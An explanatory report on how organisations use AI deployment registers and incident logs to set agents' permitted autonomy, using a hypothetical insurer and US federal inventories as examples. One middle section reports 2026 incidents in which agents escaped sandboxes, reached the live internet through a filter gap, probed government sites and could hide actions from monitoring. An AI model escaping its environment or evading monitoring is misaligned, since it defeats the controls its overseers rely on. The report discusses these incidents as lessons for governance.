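# Using AI deployment registers and incident records to decide how much autonomy to allow

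## The decision and the records it needs

An AI deployment register, which some guidance calls an AI inventory, is a maintained list of the ways an organisation uses AI. An incident log is a record of what went wrong in those uses. Organisations keep the two together to help them decide whether to hand work to an AI system and, if so, how far the system may act before a person has to approve. A sound decision also needs to take into account how much each system has run, how much failure the organisation will accept, and when someone will review the decision.

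An organisation decides how much autonomy to allow separately for each *use*, meaning one AI system doing one job in one setting. The same language model may summarise meeting notes for one department and draft letters to customers for another. Those are two uses, because the harm from a mistake differs between them.

Some uses involve an *agent*, an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, changing records or sending messages. An email program is an agent if it sends replies, but not if it only suggests them. A use's *permitted autonomy* is how far it may act without a person's approval, which is separate from how far the system is able to act. A new employee, for example, may be able to negotiate a contract but still need a manager's signature on it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) bases ExxonMobil's framework for agents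 on this distinction. The system's capability sets the highest level of autonomy available, and people choose a level at or below it after considering the possible impact, who answers for the result, and how easily it can be reversed.

*Reversibility* means whether anyone can undo an action's effects, how quickly and at what cost. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent, whose changes to a source-code repository a programmer can roll back, with an agent that runs control commands in a chemical process, which nobody can undo.

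A hypothetical insurer's departments have proposed 100 AI uses. One is an agent that would write and send about 4,000 claims letters a week, or 200,000 a year, and another is an agent that would make payments. The board could refuse all 100 or require the same approval step for each. Either would be a *blanket restriction*, meaning a ban or a uniform control on all AI uses regardless of their risk. Boards have understandable reasons for doing this, especially that they often cannot tell risky proposals from harmless ones. The insurer needs records to decide on each use separately.

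### What each record contributes

The deployment register comes first because every other record is linked to an entry in it. For each use of AI, it lists the purpose, owner, permissions, risk and status. AI Forum New Zealand's *Develop an AI System Inventory* recommends similar fields, suggests starting from an existing register of IT equipment, and warns that organisations without an inventory are "effectively blind to their AI exposure". At the insurer, the entry for the letters agent might name the claims manager as its owner and record that the agent may send letters but may not alter a claim.

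People easily confuse this list of systems with a risk register, which lists risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a risk register as a repository of risks with their priority, their owners and the plans for reducing them. "Payments to the wrong person" belongs in the insurer's risk register, and "the payments agent" belongs in its deployment register. Each use may carry many risks, some of which it may share with many other uses.

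Any register has gaps. One is *shadow AI*, which is AI that staff use for work without the organisation's approval or knowledge, for example by pasting a customer's complaint into a chatbot on their own phone to get a summary. Agents that IT staff know about can also be missing from the register. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) says that most organisations have no complete inventory of the identities their agents use to log in, and no clear owners for those identities. It supports this with a citation rather than its own count, so the claim is better evidence that the problem is common than of how common it is.

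The incident log adds a record of what went wrong. An *incident* is an event in which an AI use caused harm or acted outside its permission. A driver who hits a gatepost has had an incident, and so has one who borrows the company van without asking and returns it undamaged. Likewise, the insurer should log any change the letters agent makes to a claim, even a correct one. A *near miss* is an event that would have been an incident if a person, a control or chance had not stopped it, as when a driver brakes just short of the gatepost.

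Near misses are worth recording because they usually outnumber serious harmful events. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a paper on reporting in hospitals, takes as premises of incident reporting that numerous near misses usually come before a serious harmful event, that they have the same causes, and that the people who saw them can describe conditions that everyone will soon forget. AI systems can fail in ways no clinician would, so each organisation would have to check these premises against its own log.

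A log is more useful when every record in it links to a register entry. *AI Trust OS* (2026) proposes a governance platform where testers attack registered systems to find weaknesses, and each resulting incident record stays permanently linked to the system's entry. The same link is useful for failures in live work. Without it, the insurer would have a list of wrong letters but no quick way to see which agent wrote them or what that agent had permission to do.

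An incident count is hard to interpret unless you know how much the AI has been used. Twenty wrong letters would be alarming out of 1,000 but might not be out of 200,000. *Exposure* is the amount of use, measured in actions, cases or hours, and dividing incidents by exposure gives a rate. If the insurer's staff find that 20 of the 200,000 letters in a year state the wrong settlement amount, the rate is 1 in 10,000.

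In this report, "exposure" is a count of how often something ran, but neighbouring fields use the word differently. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the likelihood of an event multiplied by its impact as an example of risk exposure. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), advice to banks, model exposure means how much a model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can measure it by the size of the portfolio concerned.

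An incident log contains only what somebody noticed and wrote down. The *detection rate* is the share of real incidents that the organisation notices and records. For example, a proofreader who catches eight misprints out of ten has a detection rate of 80%.

The inspector general of the US health department has measured something close to this for hospitals. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, reviewers identified cases of harm among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, then checked whether the hospitals' own systems had caught them. The systems had missed half, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly and staff had not thought of the event as harm. TechTarget, a trade publisher, gives the share as 49% for events in October 2018 and notes that the inspector general's 2012 report had put it at 86%.

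If the insurer also caught only half of its wrong letters, the 20 it recorded would imply a total of about 40, and the rate would be 2 in 10,000. The hospital figure shows that a well-established reporting system can miss a great deal, though it is not an estimate of the insurer's own detection rate. It also shows that the incident count may rise as reporting improves, even if the work gets no more dangerous.

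To decide whether 2 wrong amounts per 10,000 letters is too many, the insurer needs a *risk tolerance*, the measurable limit of loss or failure that it accepts for a use or a class of uses. Suppose, for illustration, that it accepts 1.5 per 10,000. The rate taken directly from the log (1) is within that limit, but the rate corrected for missed cases (2) exceeds it. The same 20 letters could therefore justify either leaving the agent's autonomy unchanged or restricting it, depending on the detection rate, which the insurer has to measure separately.

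The last part of the decision is when to review it. A use of AI can have a set review date and also be reviewed after a trigger, such as an incident. At a review, the organisation may raise the use's permitted autonomy (*promotion*) or lower it (*demotion*). For example, the letters agent might start with a clerk approving every letter and later send the routine ones by itself, or go back to full approval after a bad month.

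### Risk appetite and risk tolerance

*Risk appetite* is, broadly, the kinds and amount of risk that senior leaders will accept in pursuit of their aims. Organisations often write down this general attitude and believe they have set a limit, but a limit needs a *risk tolerance*, which is specific enough to check. Parents who say they don't like their children being out late have expressed an appetite, and they set a tolerance when they add "home by nine on a school night", because everyone in the house can tell whether a child has kept to it.

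Quinn and colleagues say a tolerance statement is always more specific than the appetite statement it comes from, and they illustrate this with invented examples. A retailer whose customers expect reliability has an appetite for only minimal disruption to its websites. Under its tolerance statement, regional managers may permit outages of up to 4 hours for no more than 5% of customers. A university accepts that students will lose some laptops but has no appetite for losing sensitive data. Its tolerance is that up to 10% of the laptops may go missing, but only if the university prohibits storing sensitive information on them, since the 10% would otherwise be reckless.

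The insurer's statement "we are careful with what we tell claimants" is an appetite. A clerk with last month's figures could not use it to tell whether the letters agent had passed or failed. With the limit of 1.5 per 10,000, the clerk could, provided the insurer also defines a wrong amount and the measurement period.

Definitions of risk tolerance vary. Wolters Kluwer, a business software and information company, quotes a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization that defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk after risk treatment". That definition describes something much closer to an attitude than to a number. An organisation that already follows that vocabulary can keep it, but it still needs a measurable limit, under some name, to compare the incident rate with.

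### Where the practice comes from

The register developed from the equipment lists that security teams keep. The first security control from the Center for Internet Security (CIS) is an inventory of every device. CIS explains that "Enterprises cannot defend what they do not know they have". The inventory is partly meant to find unauthorised devices, the hardware precursor of shadow AI.

Banks extended the idea from machines to models, meaning complex quantitative methods that produce estimates such as credit scores. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance in April 2011, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, and the three agencies replaced it in April 2026. The new text from the Federal Reserve and its partners describes a model inventory as common industry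 practice and calls for enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all of them together. The level of oversight can vary with the stakes. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may be enough to identify and monitor it, while a model with large consequences warrants much more rigorous oversight. The text also notes that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if someone misapplies it, which is the same reason for registering uses of AI and not just systems.

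The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the 2026 guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it is not the obvious template it would otherwise be. They plan to ask the public for information on banks' use of both. For now, a bank that wants to govern an agent can borrow the guidance's principles but cannot cite it as covering agents. The guidance is not binding even where it applies.

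Incident reporting grew out of a plane crash. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control on the approach to Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), investigators then learned that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

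The US aviation regulator responded by paying NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to run a reporting system that would be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. The system opened on April 15, 1976 and has since received over 2.3 million reports. NASA says it contributed to several changes in how crews work, but concedes that nobody can know how many accidents it prevented.

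Medicine came to this later. According to *The Moment of Patient Safety*, a history of the British health service, managers before 2000 had few systems for learning from cases where treatment harmed a patient, and those systems worked badly. Doctors had run confidential enquiries into particular kinds of death since the 1950s. But the profession tended to treat an error as one person's failing, and doctors feared lawsuits, so little was known about how often harm occurred. An AI incident log can also fail to show how often harm occurs if staff expect to be blamed for the bad letters they report.

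### Why agents make the records more pressing

When an AI system only gives advice, the person taking it can catch a mistake before acting on it. Zheng and colleagues observe that once agents begin to act, failures become actions. The insurer's letters agent sends roughly 800 letters each working day, so a fault that goes unnoticed from Monday morning to Friday evening could reach 4,000 claimants. The payments agent may act less often, but its mistakes are harder to fix. The insurer can send a corrected letter after a wrong one, but it has to recover a wrong payment from whoever received it.

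Agents are also harder to list than servers because they don't show up in an equipment inventory. David Baum, interviewed in TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*, describes developers who build an agent as a side project, then move to another job and forget to turn it off, while its underlying model and the tools it can reach keep changing. Other agents come with software that a company already subscribes to, and many of these are on by default. Baum runs a company that sells AI governance software, so he benefits if the problem looks large, but his examples are specific enough for an organisation to check for them.

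He gives one example that matters for the incident rate. After a model upgrade, a system's confidence in a judgement may rise just enough to cross a threshold the old model never reached, and the system then takes a decision nobody meant it to take, even though its written permissions have not changed. If the insurer's supplier replaces the model behind the letters agent after ten weeks, the first 40,000 letters are evidence about a system that is no longer running, and a rate that combines them with the later letters may hide worse performance by the new model. The insurer can separate the two groups only if the register shows which model was in service when each letter went out.

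## Why organisations restrict all AI uses alike

A board that can't tell which AI uses are hazardous may be financially right to ban them all. Suppose the insurer's board believes that 10 of the 100 proposed uses are hazardous but doesn't know which 10. Each use would earn €20,000 over a year, and each hazardous one would also cost €300,000 in wrong payments, compensation and staff time. If the board allows all 100, the insurer earns €2.0 million but incurs €3.0 million in costs, a net loss of €1.0 million. If the board bans them all, the insurer neither earns nor loses anything, so the ban is the better choice.

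The result is the same if the board considers each proposal separately. A use picked at random earns €20,000 and has a 1 in 10 chance of costing €300,000, which is an expected cost of €30,000, so it loses €10,000 on average. If the board has only a list of product names, it has to apply that estimate to a tool for summarising meetings as well as to the payments agent, so it refuses every use.

### What it is worth to tell uses apart

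Now suppose the insurer builds a register, and reviewers use it to stop proposals that look hazardous. They catch 8 of the 10 hazardous uses and wrongly stop 9 of the 90 safe ones. That leaves 81 safe uses and 2 hazardous ones. Together, the 83 uses earn €1.66 million, but the 2 hazardous ones cost €600,000, so the insurer's net gain is €1.06 million.

Decision theorists call this kind of improvement the *value of information*, which is how much better the best available choice is with the information than without it. Without the register, the insurer's best choice was the ban, which earned zero, so the register is worth up to €1.06 million a year, minus the cost of keeping it.

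Perfect sorting would have earned the insurer €1.8 million, all from the 90 safe uses. Most of the shortfall comes from the two hazardous uses that the reviewers missed, which together lose a net €560,000. The nine safe uses they wrongly stopped would have earned only €180,000. On these figures, catching one more hazardous use is worth as much as releasing 14 safe ones, so the reviewers are right to be fairly suspicious. But they don't need to be especially accurate, because the register would still leave the insurer better off than the ban if they caught only five of the ten hazardous uses and stopped the same nine safe ones.

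The answer depends heavily on how much harm a hazardous use does:

| Yearly cost of one hazardous use | Allow all 100 | Sort them with the register | Ban all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €30,000 | gain of €1.70m | gain of €1.60m | 0 |
| €300,000 | loss of €1.0m | gain of €1.06m | 0 |
| €830,000 | loss of €6.3m | 0 | 0 |
| €1,000,000 | loss of €8.0m | loss of €0.34m | 0 |

When the harm is small, sorting uses isn't worthwhile because reviewers block too many useful ones. When the harm is moderate, the register is the best option by a wide margin. Once a hazardous use costs more than €830,000, the two that reviewers miss lose more than the other 81 earn, and the ban is again the best option.

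The €300,000 is also an average, and the hazards that reviewers miss may cost more. If one of the two missed hazards cost €300,000 and the other €1.5 million, the insurer would lose €140,000 overall. It could reduce that risk by banning every use that can move money and sorting the rest, but it can't identify those uses without the register.

### Who gets the blame

The calculations so far include only the insurer's money. The manager who signs an approval also risks their reputation, so they may refuse even when the records are good.

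Suppose the register and some testing put the chance that the meeting summariser is hazardous at 2%. The insurer should expect to gain €14,000 from it, which is €20,000 in earnings less €6,000 in expected harm. But the manager will get little credit for €14,000 of saved time spread across a department. If the tool leaks the minutes of a confidential meeting, people will want to know who approved it. Refusing the tool carries no such risk for the manager, because nobody will see the benefit that the insurer missed.

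This argument rests on incentives, and their strength will vary between organisations. It suggests that a register should list refused uses as well as approved ones, with an owner for each refusal and an estimate of what the use would have earned. An incident log would never include the €180,000 lost by wrongly stopping nine uses.

### Halting everything after an incident

Some organisations restrict every AI use after a single incident because they can't quickly tell which uses are affected. Suppose a claimant tells an insurer that a letter contains somebody else's medical details. The fault might be in the agent that writes the letters, or in a connection to the customer database that other agents also use. If nobody has recorded which agents share that connection, finding out could take two weeks, while switching off every agent takes a few minutes.

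The halt is also fairly cheap at first. The 83 uses together earn about €32,000 a week, so a two-week halt costs about €64,000. That is worth paying if the halt has more than a 21% chance of preventing one €300,000 loss. If the register showed that only six uses share the connection, the insurer could switch off just those six for two weeks for under €5,000.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has halted work in this way more than once in 2026. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cybersecurity test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. It also paused one kind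 of training on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI said in August that it wanted time to bring its monitoring and security up to its own standards.

The September halt followed an incident in a single training run, described in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to find information using a stored copy of the web, without live internet access, found a gap in the filter on domain-name lookups and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. If other runs relied on the same network restrictions, as they presumably did, stopping only this one would have been hard to justify.

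When OpenAI paused training of its latest models, it could not have stated the full extent of its agents' misbehaviour. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that it was reviewing several summer incidents on federal websites. The next day, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was still trying to understand "petabytes of agent activity logs" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*). OpenAI attributed the pause to the gap in its network restrictions, not to incomplete records, and made resuming training conditional on fixing and testing those restrictions.

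The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports a 23 October announcement that OpenAI had restarted training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the restart 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before it restarted training.

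Those findings are good evidence that halting everything was right. The first agent used one of several gaps, and halting only that run would have left other runs exposed to the rest. The evidence that it was safe to restart is weaker, because it comes mainly from OpenAI. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

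OpenAI also restarted before it had finished reviewing its logs, which it expected to take months, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). An organisation can reasonably do this if it has good evidence that its controls work now, even if it doesn't yet know everything that went wrong. The insurer could restart its letters agent after fixing the database connection and testing the fix, while staff were still tracing which claimants had received the wrong letters.

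### Restrictions in ordinary companies

Large companies had already tried blanket restrictions when ChatGPT was new. Samsung barred staff from using generative AI on company devices and internal networks in May 2023, after employees had put internal source code into ChatGPT. Bloomberg, which saw Samsung's memo on the restriction, reported that the company was worried that data on outside servers would be hard to retrieve or delete. In the memo, Samsung called the restriction temporary, until it had a secure way to use such tools. That November, Samsung presented Gauss, a family of AI models it had developed and was using to help its staff with their work.

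JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT in February 2023. CNBC reported in August 2024 that the bank had given more than 60,000 employees an assistant that used OpenAI's technology. Samsung and JPMorgan both moved from restricting a public tool to offering staff a version that they controlled. The earlier restrictions may still have been justified, since a company may need time to build the safer version. There is also no reason to think that either company acted because it lacked a register. Samsung was worried about where its data would end up, and a register would not have recovered the source code.

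By September 2026 companies were more likely to limit what agents could do than to ban AI outright. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) describes firms restricting what agents may do and which systems they may reach, and deciding when a person must step in. It cites a report by the IT services company Infosys and the advisory firm HfS Research that drew on 500 large organisations. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

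The report attributes this caution to weak governance, limited data access, unclear accountability and worries about cybersecurity. Infosys sells services to companies adopting AI, so it has an interest in presenting caution as a problem that companies can pay to solve. The figures also don't show whether a company restricts all its agents to simple tasks by rule or assessed each one and decided it was fit only for simple tasks.

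### The case for a blanket restriction

The case for treating all uses alike is strongest where the harm is irreversible. An organisation can correct a mistaken refusal next month, but it may never recover a leaked medical record or a payment to a fraudster. In the insurer's example, if each hazardous use costs more than €830,000, even a reasonably good register isn't good enough to justify treating uses differently. An organisation that has just started its register may also not know whether its reviewers catch eight hazards in ten or only three.

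Organisations also often lose little by waiting. Many proposed uses save some staff time on work that people already do adequately, so an organisation that waits a quarter loses little more than that quarter's savings. Delay matters more where the AI does something that staff can't, such as checking every claim for signs of fraud when people have time to check one in fifty.

A uniform rule is also easier to enforce. An IT team can build "No agent may send anything outside the company" into the agents' permissions and check it in an afternoon. A rule such as "Agents may send routine letters, except to vulnerable claimants" requires somebody to decide which letters are routine and which claimants are vulnerable, and each department will argue that its own letters are routine.

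Some critics would restrict agents as a class even if the records were excellent. Calvin Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University quoted in Business Standard, thinks it is a "really bad idea" to have systems carry out a language model's plans without supervision. He objects because their output is unpredictable, not because he thinks they are malicious. A clean record is less reassuring if the next plan may be unlike all the earlier ones.

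That is a serious objection to letting an agent make payments alone, but a much weaker one to using an agent that occasionally files meeting notes in the wrong folder. Sharda Tickoo of TrendAI, a security company, argues in the same article for containing the damage from a wrong decision, for example by using several specialised agents with narrow access instead of one with access to everything. An organisation that can limit the damage this way can tolerate a good deal of unpredictability, but it has to know what each agent can access.

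### What a blanket restriction costs

The most obvious cost is the benefit the organisation gives up. In the insurer's example, this is €1.06 million a year, the difference between the ban and the register.

The ban may also lose money, because the zero in the table assumes that everyone obeys. Suppose staff secretly continue 20 of the 100 uses, 2 of them hazardous. Those 20 earn €400,000 and cost €600,000, so the insurer loses €200,000 despite the ban. It also learns less from them, since an employee who has used a forbidden chatbot is unlikely to report its mistakes. A ban is easier to evade for some uses than for others. Anyone with a phone can get a summary from a chatbot, but the payments agent can't run unless someone gives it access to the payment system.

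Shadow AI is common. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, found that almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, including by putting sensitive company information into free public tools. It is therefore unwise to assume that a ban has stopped the use it forbids. The survey doesn't show that bans cause shadow AI, because the respondents worked under many different policies. Showing that would require comparing similar workplaces with stricter and looser rules, or following the same workplace before and after a ban.

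A ban also stops the organisation from gathering the evidence that might end it. While the letters agent is off, it has no exposure, so the insurer can't calculate an incident rate. A year later the board will know as little about the agent as it did when it imposed the ban, and will probably renew the ban for the same reasons. Testing can provide evidence in the meantime. OpenAI learned a great deal about its weaknesses during its September pause because it spent the time attacking its own controls. The insurer could have the agent write letters for last year's claims, without sending them, and compare the amounts with what the company actually paid.

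### Gartner's diagnosis

The consultancy Gartner made a stronger claim in May 2026. Its analyst Shiva Varma said, as IT-Online reports, that companies treat the governance of agents as binary, "either locked down or fully trusted", and called this the root cause of failure. He said that applying the same controls to every agent restricts the more autonomous ones too little and simple ones too much, which slows work down and encourages staff to build their own tools out of sight.

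If the insurer requires a clerk's approval for every use, a clerk has to approve each meeting summary before anyone may read it, and the payments agent gets no stricter check than the summaries. Gartner recommends matching controls to four levels of autonomy, from agents that only read information to those that act alone.

Gartner describes a plausible way for things to go wrong, but it gives no data for calling this the "root cause", so that label is the consultancy's opinion. Agents fail for plenty of other reasons. In the September incident at OpenAI, the immediate fault was a gap in a network filter, which could occur in an organisation with any number of autonomy levels. The claim that excessive restriction encourages hidden development needs the same kind of before-and-after evidence as the claim that bans cause shadow AI.

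Gartner also predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they identify only after incidents in live use. ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail* repeats the figure in its opening line. The figure is a forecast, not a count of companies that have already done this. Even if it comes true, it will be hard to interpret, because a company that lowers an agent's autonomy after an incident may be doing what it should. The worrying part is that companies would find the gaps only after something had gone wrong.

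### Making a ban temporary

A temporary ban is much easier to defend if the organisation writes down what it covers, when it ends and what information would justify lifting it sooner. After the complaint about medical details, for example, the insurer might decide that no agent connected to the customer database may send or change anything until 30 June. The head of claims would lift the ban earlier if the IT team found the fault, identified the affected letters and ran a batch of old claims through the repaired system without another mix-up. Agents without access to the database would keep working.

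The scope of a restriction should match the suspected fault as closely as the organisation's knowledge allows. If the insurer doesn't know which agents use the database, it may have to stop all of them on the first day, then restart each one once someone confirms that it doesn't use the database. OpenAI's September pause covered its most capable models and used a broad definition of tool use, but it did not cover everything the company ran. OpenAI also treated the model involved in the incident differently and, according to IANS, said it would not resume training that model.

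Lifting the ban should depend on information that someone can obtain. If the condition is "until we are confident that AI is safe", nobody knows what to find out. OpenAI's conditions were more useful because its engineers could check whether they had closed the gap and could carry out further attacks on the system. Samsung's 2023 condition was that it would first prepare security measures, which gave staff something to work on but didn't specify how much would be enough.

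OpenAI's pause ended after 11 days, although the company had announced no end date. An AI company has strong commercial reasons to resume training its best models. An insurer that has switched off a few agents is under less pressure to restart them, so it has more need of an end date. Once that date is set, anyone who wants to keep the ban longer has to argue for it. Otherwise, somebody has to propose lifting the ban and take the blame if it goes badly, so the safest course for any individual is to leave it in place.

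When the ban reaches its end date, the insurer should decide whether to renew it for each agent. If the IT team still hasn't found the fault by 30 June, the insurer can renew the ban for the agents that send letters or make payments, with a new end date and a note of what the team has learned so far. It can let the ban lapse for an agent that only sorts claims into folders, provided the agent cannot pass on what it reads and staff can put the claims back.

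## Building and maintaining the deployment register

To renew a ban for some agents and lift it for others, the insurer needs a register entry for each agent that shows what it does and what it can access. Somebody has to decide what counts as one entry, look for unreported uses, and keep the entries correct after the people who wrote them have left or changed roles.

The US government keeps a large public register of its AI uses. A December 2020 executive order told federal agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI, according to *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, and auditors and researchers have looked closely at what is missing from it.

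### Choosing what counts as one entry

An organisation could list its AI by model, product, agent or use. Each choice hides something:

| Unit | One entry at the insurer | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that several departments rent from one supplier | It summarises meetings for one department and writes to claimants for another |
| Product | A claims-handling package | Which of its AI features staff have switched on |
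| Agent | The letters agent | A second department has started using it to write to brokers |
| Use | The letters agent writing to claimants about settlements | Other uses depend on the same model and the same database connection |

The insurer lists deployments by use because it decides how much autonomy to allow for each use. This hides which uses share a model or connection, but the insurer can fix that by recording both in every entry. If the supplier announces a fault in a model, anyone can filter the register for the uses that depend on it.

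People can still disagree about where one use ends and another begins. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), describes a system built to choose tax returns for research audits. Two other IRS business units later adopted it to choose returns that looked noncompliant, but all three uses shared one entry. GAO wanted separate entries, but IRS officials disagreed because the uses had similar goals. GAO's view is better for a register used to make decisions, since each programme affects different taxpayers and may carry different risks. The insurer could open a new entry whenever a system starts affecting different people or gains a new permission.

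### Finding the uses

Contracts are a good place to start because the purchasing department already has them. About 80% of the IRS's AI uses involved some contracting. But a contract may not mention AI. IRS officials told GAO they hadn't known that ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities for the agency, was using AI in its service. Purchasing staff said that contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants, not the technology. GAO suggested that the purchasing staff get more search terms from the AI governance team and check the most likely matches by hand. The insurer could also ask every supplier to declare any AI in its service and to tell the insurer before adding more.

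Access records can reveal agents that nobody bought separately. An agent needs a credential to read the claims database, such as a key or an account of its own. The IT team can list every credential that doesn't belong to a person and find out what uses each one. Login records also show which outside services staff sign in to with their company accounts.

Network logs show which office computers connect to known AI services. They would reveal that an employee used a chatbot on a work laptop to handle a complaint, but not that an employee did so on a phone over a mobile network. They also don't show what the employee was trying to do, so the insurer has to ask its staff. Staff are more likely to answer honestly if the insurer gives them a month to declare, without punishment, which AI services they use, and quickly tells them whether they may keep using them.

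Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of how many uses both missed. Suppose the credential search finds 60 uses and the staff declarations find 50, with 40 on both lists. The declarations found 40 of the 60 uses in the credential search, or two-thirds. If they found two-thirds of all uses, the total is about 75. The two searches found 70 between them, so about 5 remain. Ecologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make a use more likely to be on the other. In practice, a use that is hard to find in one search is often hard to find in the other, so the true number missing is probably higher.

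### A complete entry

Every entry needs an owner with the authority to stop the use. The claims manager is a better owner for the letters agent than the engineer who installed it, even though the engineer may know more about it, because the manager can decide that clerks will write the letters tomorrow. A deputy is also useful in case the owner leaves. After large staff cuts at the IRS in 2025, officials told GAO that the remaining staff could have trouble working out which AI uses were active, paused or cancelled.

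The insurer's entry for the letters agent, as it stands on 24 May, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID and name | CL-014, settlement letters to claimants |
| Owner and deputy | Claims manager; deputy claims manager |
| Purpose | Tell claimants the outcome of a claim and the amount the insurer will pay |
| People affected | Claimants, including people with medical claims |
| Data | Claim file, name and address, medical details where the claim involves them |
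| Tools | Customer database connection DB-2, letter templates, postal and email service |
| Write permissions | May send letters; may not alter a claim or start a payment |
| Permitted autonomy | A clerk approves every letter |
| Model version | Version A, 4 January to 14 March; version B since 15 March |
| Reversibility | Staff can send a corrected letter within two working days, but cannot take back medical details sent to a stranger |
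| Exposure | 40,000 letters under version A and 40,000 under version B, to 23 May |
| Risk class | High, because a misdirected letter could reveal medical details |
| Status | Live |
| Records | Links to the supplier's contract, test results, incident log and next review date |

An agent's tools and write permissions need separate fields in the register. Two agents may both connect to the customer database, but one that only reads it can't overwrite a claimant's address. The entry should describe the permissions the IT system enforces. If the claims manager has told the agent not to alter claims but its credential allows it to, the entry should record that it can.

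The IRS accepted entries that contained little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because officials preferred a partial record to none. GAO suggested requiring the key fields at the first submission. The insurer could combine the two approaches by accepting a two-line entry on the day someone has an idea, but refusing to issue a credential for live data until the entry is complete.

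To sort entries by risk, reviewers can consider the worst plausible mistake, how many people it would reach before anybody noticed, and whether staff could undo it. A meeting summary that leaves out an action point is a low risk. The letters agent is a high risk because it handles medical details, even though most of its mistakes would be small. Reviewers should write down the reason for each rating, so that a later reader can tell whether it still holds.

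When a use ends, the owner should mark its entry as retired and have the IT team cancel its credentials. The federal rules are in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that runs the inventory. An agency must list a discontinued use as retired in the next inventory and may then drop it, but it may never reuse its ID for another use. The insurer has good reason to keep retired entries longer, since a claimant may complain about a letter years after the agent that wrote it was retired.

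### Purchased features and personal agents

Individual entries become impractical when AI is a standard part of office software. For 2025, OMB therefore listed 20 common tasks, including transcribing meetings, drafting documents and sorting email, that an agency may certify once for the whole organisation. Agencies must still report high-impact uses individually. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* goes a little further by including a separate spreadsheet of estimated licence numbers for each kind of common tool.

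This shortcut leaves the government's most widespread AI with the least detailed records. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compared three editions of the inventory and found that 37 of the 45 agencies in the separate file named Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The file doesn't record what data staff give Copilot or who oversees their use of it.

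The insurer could group such uses by what the AI can do. One entry might cover all 600 licences for a writing assistant that drafts text for its user and can't send anything. The head of IT would own the entry, and the number of active users would give a rough measure of exposure.

Small personal agents can have a group entry too. An employee may build one in ten minutes to sort an inbox and abandon it within a week, so if each one required a form, the register would soon be inaccurate. The insurer could allow any number of agents that read only their maker's files and write only to that person's drafts, provided the IT system enforces those limits. The insurer could also have each agent switch off after 90 days unless its maker renews it, so that forgotten agents don't keep running. An agent that has to send messages outside the company or change a shared record would need its own entry.

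### Reading the federal totals

News reports differ on how fast the federal inventory grew. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives an increase of 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024. *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (Smith, 2026) puts the 2024 figure at 2,133, which would make the increase 69%.

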